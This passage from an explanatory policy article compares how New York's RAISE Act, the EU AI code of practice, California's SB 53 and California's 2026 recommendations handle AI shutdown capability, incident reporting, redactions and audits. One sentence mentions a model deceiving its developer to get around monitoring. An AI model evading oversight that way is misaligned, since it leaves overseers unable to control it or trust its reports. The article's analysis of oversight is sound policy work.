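New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to publish a safety plan with "appropriate redactions", for reasons such as public safety, trade secrets and privacy. State officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. If the plan described the off-switch, an official who suspected that a company was hiding a weak one could have compared the two copies.

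Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that largely replaced its wording with California's. The law takes effect at the start of 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Banking regulators are used to inspecting confidential records, so the office may scrutinize what companies submit more closely than the law requires.

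### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice issued in July 2025 describes one way to comply with them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies to developers either way. Developers that sign the code's chapter on safety and security promise to write a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model that could pose them.

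Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office the full documents, with "unredacted" access to their framework within five business days of approving it. The public gets a "summarised version" of the framework and the reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can leave out whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the clause doesn't require them to say what they left out.

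California and the EU made opposite choices. California requires companies to explain each redaction in their published frameworks, but no official has to check the missing text. Readers of a European summary have to trust the AI Office, which can read everything. The AI Office can notice if a company uses secrecy to hide a poor safeguard, provided it has enough engineers to study the documents. Its access to those documents also makes it an attractive target for thieves.

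The code doesn't specifically require an off-switch for a running model. Signatories promise to take steps such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model if the risks become unacceptable. A company would have to describe its off-switch to the AI Office only if it regards the switch as one of its main safeguards.

Another part of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants, treats off-switches more like the emergency stops on factory machines. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The instructions for customers must cover these arrangements, so the person who may need the button learns where it is.

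### How quickly would officials hear about an incident?

Each of these rules sets a different deadline for reporting an incident. OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert about the Hugging Face break-in on July 19, 2026. The table shows when a report would have been due under each rule if the rule had been in force, had covered the incident, and had counted time from that alert.

| Rule | Deadline | Latest date for a report |
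|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | August 3 |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | August 3 |
| EU code of practice | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | July 24 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | July 22 |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | 48 hours | July 21 |

OpenAI told the public on July 21, so it would have met even the shortest deadline. The longer ones would have let it wait almost two more weeks to tell officials. An official who doesn't know about an incident can't order a shutdown, so a reporting deadline also limits how soon a government can use an off-switch. None of these deadlines would have helped before July 19, because they only start running when the company notices the incident.

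SB 53 might not have applied. It counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if the model kills or injures someone. It counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom's order of September 18, 2026 asked experts to consider an off-switch, along with independent audits. It didn't itself require an off-switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes. The panel's four members were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Goldman said two of the hardest questions were who verifies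 a company's safety claims and "whether a model can be reliably shut down".

The recommendations, released on November 18, would require developers to write shutdown plans and have them verified, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost reports that the state would use this power if a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself, and that developers of large systems would have to "demonstrate the ability to shut down models in emergencies".

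The requirement to demonstrate a shutdown is the main difference from the AI Kill Switch Act, which only requires a company to be able to shut its model down. Demonstrations are more useful if the company repeats them often. If a working switch has a 2% chance of breaking each month, one that passed a demonstration a year ago has a 22% chance of being broken today. Demonstrations every three months would keep that chance below 6%. Stopping a small test model on one server also shows little about whether the company could stop a model running in a dozen data centres.

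The panel also wants the state to license auditors and to revoke the licence of any that lose their independence or expertise. The state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. An auditor that relied on the state for work would have less reason to overlook a failed demonstration, but might feel pressure to please the state.

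Other recommendations would give outsiders more information without revealing how any switch works. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, including the electrician with the seized breaker. Companies would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would set its own standards for safety, security and transparency.

None of this is law yet. State legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Whoever writes the bill will have to decide who is told when a demonstration fails. If the result goes into the same confidential files as today's incident reports, customers could keep relying on a model that its developer can't turn off.

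### Could Washington stop the states from requiring more?

Congress might prevent states from adding requirements of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could block a California law requiring companies to show auditors a working shutdown.

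On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one does. No matching bill text was available by the end of the month. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Disclosure laws also matter outside the places that pass them. In September 2026, the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the government's reason, which was that superintelligent systems would be created in the United States. By this reasoning, a British shutdown order would do little about an American system running in American data centres.

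A government in that position still has an interest in knowing whether American companies can stop their own systems. It can read anything California makes them publish, but it won't see a confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services unless someone shares it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world.

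### Who would learn each fact?

The table shows who would learn each of the eight facts under the rules as they stand. "Nobody" means the company doesn't have to tell anyone outside, though it may choose to. Officials who can legally demand documents could find out more. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a column because their wording is so similar. The column for the EU code assumes the company lists its off-switch among its safeguards. California's recommendations would let overseers see test results, but legislators have yet to settle most of the other details.

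| Fact | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public | Nobody | Overseers, with a summary for the public |
| Design | Nobody, though the government's general standards are public | Nobody | Overseers |
| Location | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Trigger conditions | Public for a government order, nobody for the company's own rules | Public in outline, with redactions | Overseers, with a summary for the public |
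| Authorised people | Public for government officials, nobody for company staff | Nobody | Overseers, by role |
| Credentials | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Test results | Nobody before a shutdown order, then overseers | Nobody | Overseers |
| Known flaws | Overseers, if a flaw leads to a listed incident | Overseers, if a flaw leads to a critical incident | Overseers |
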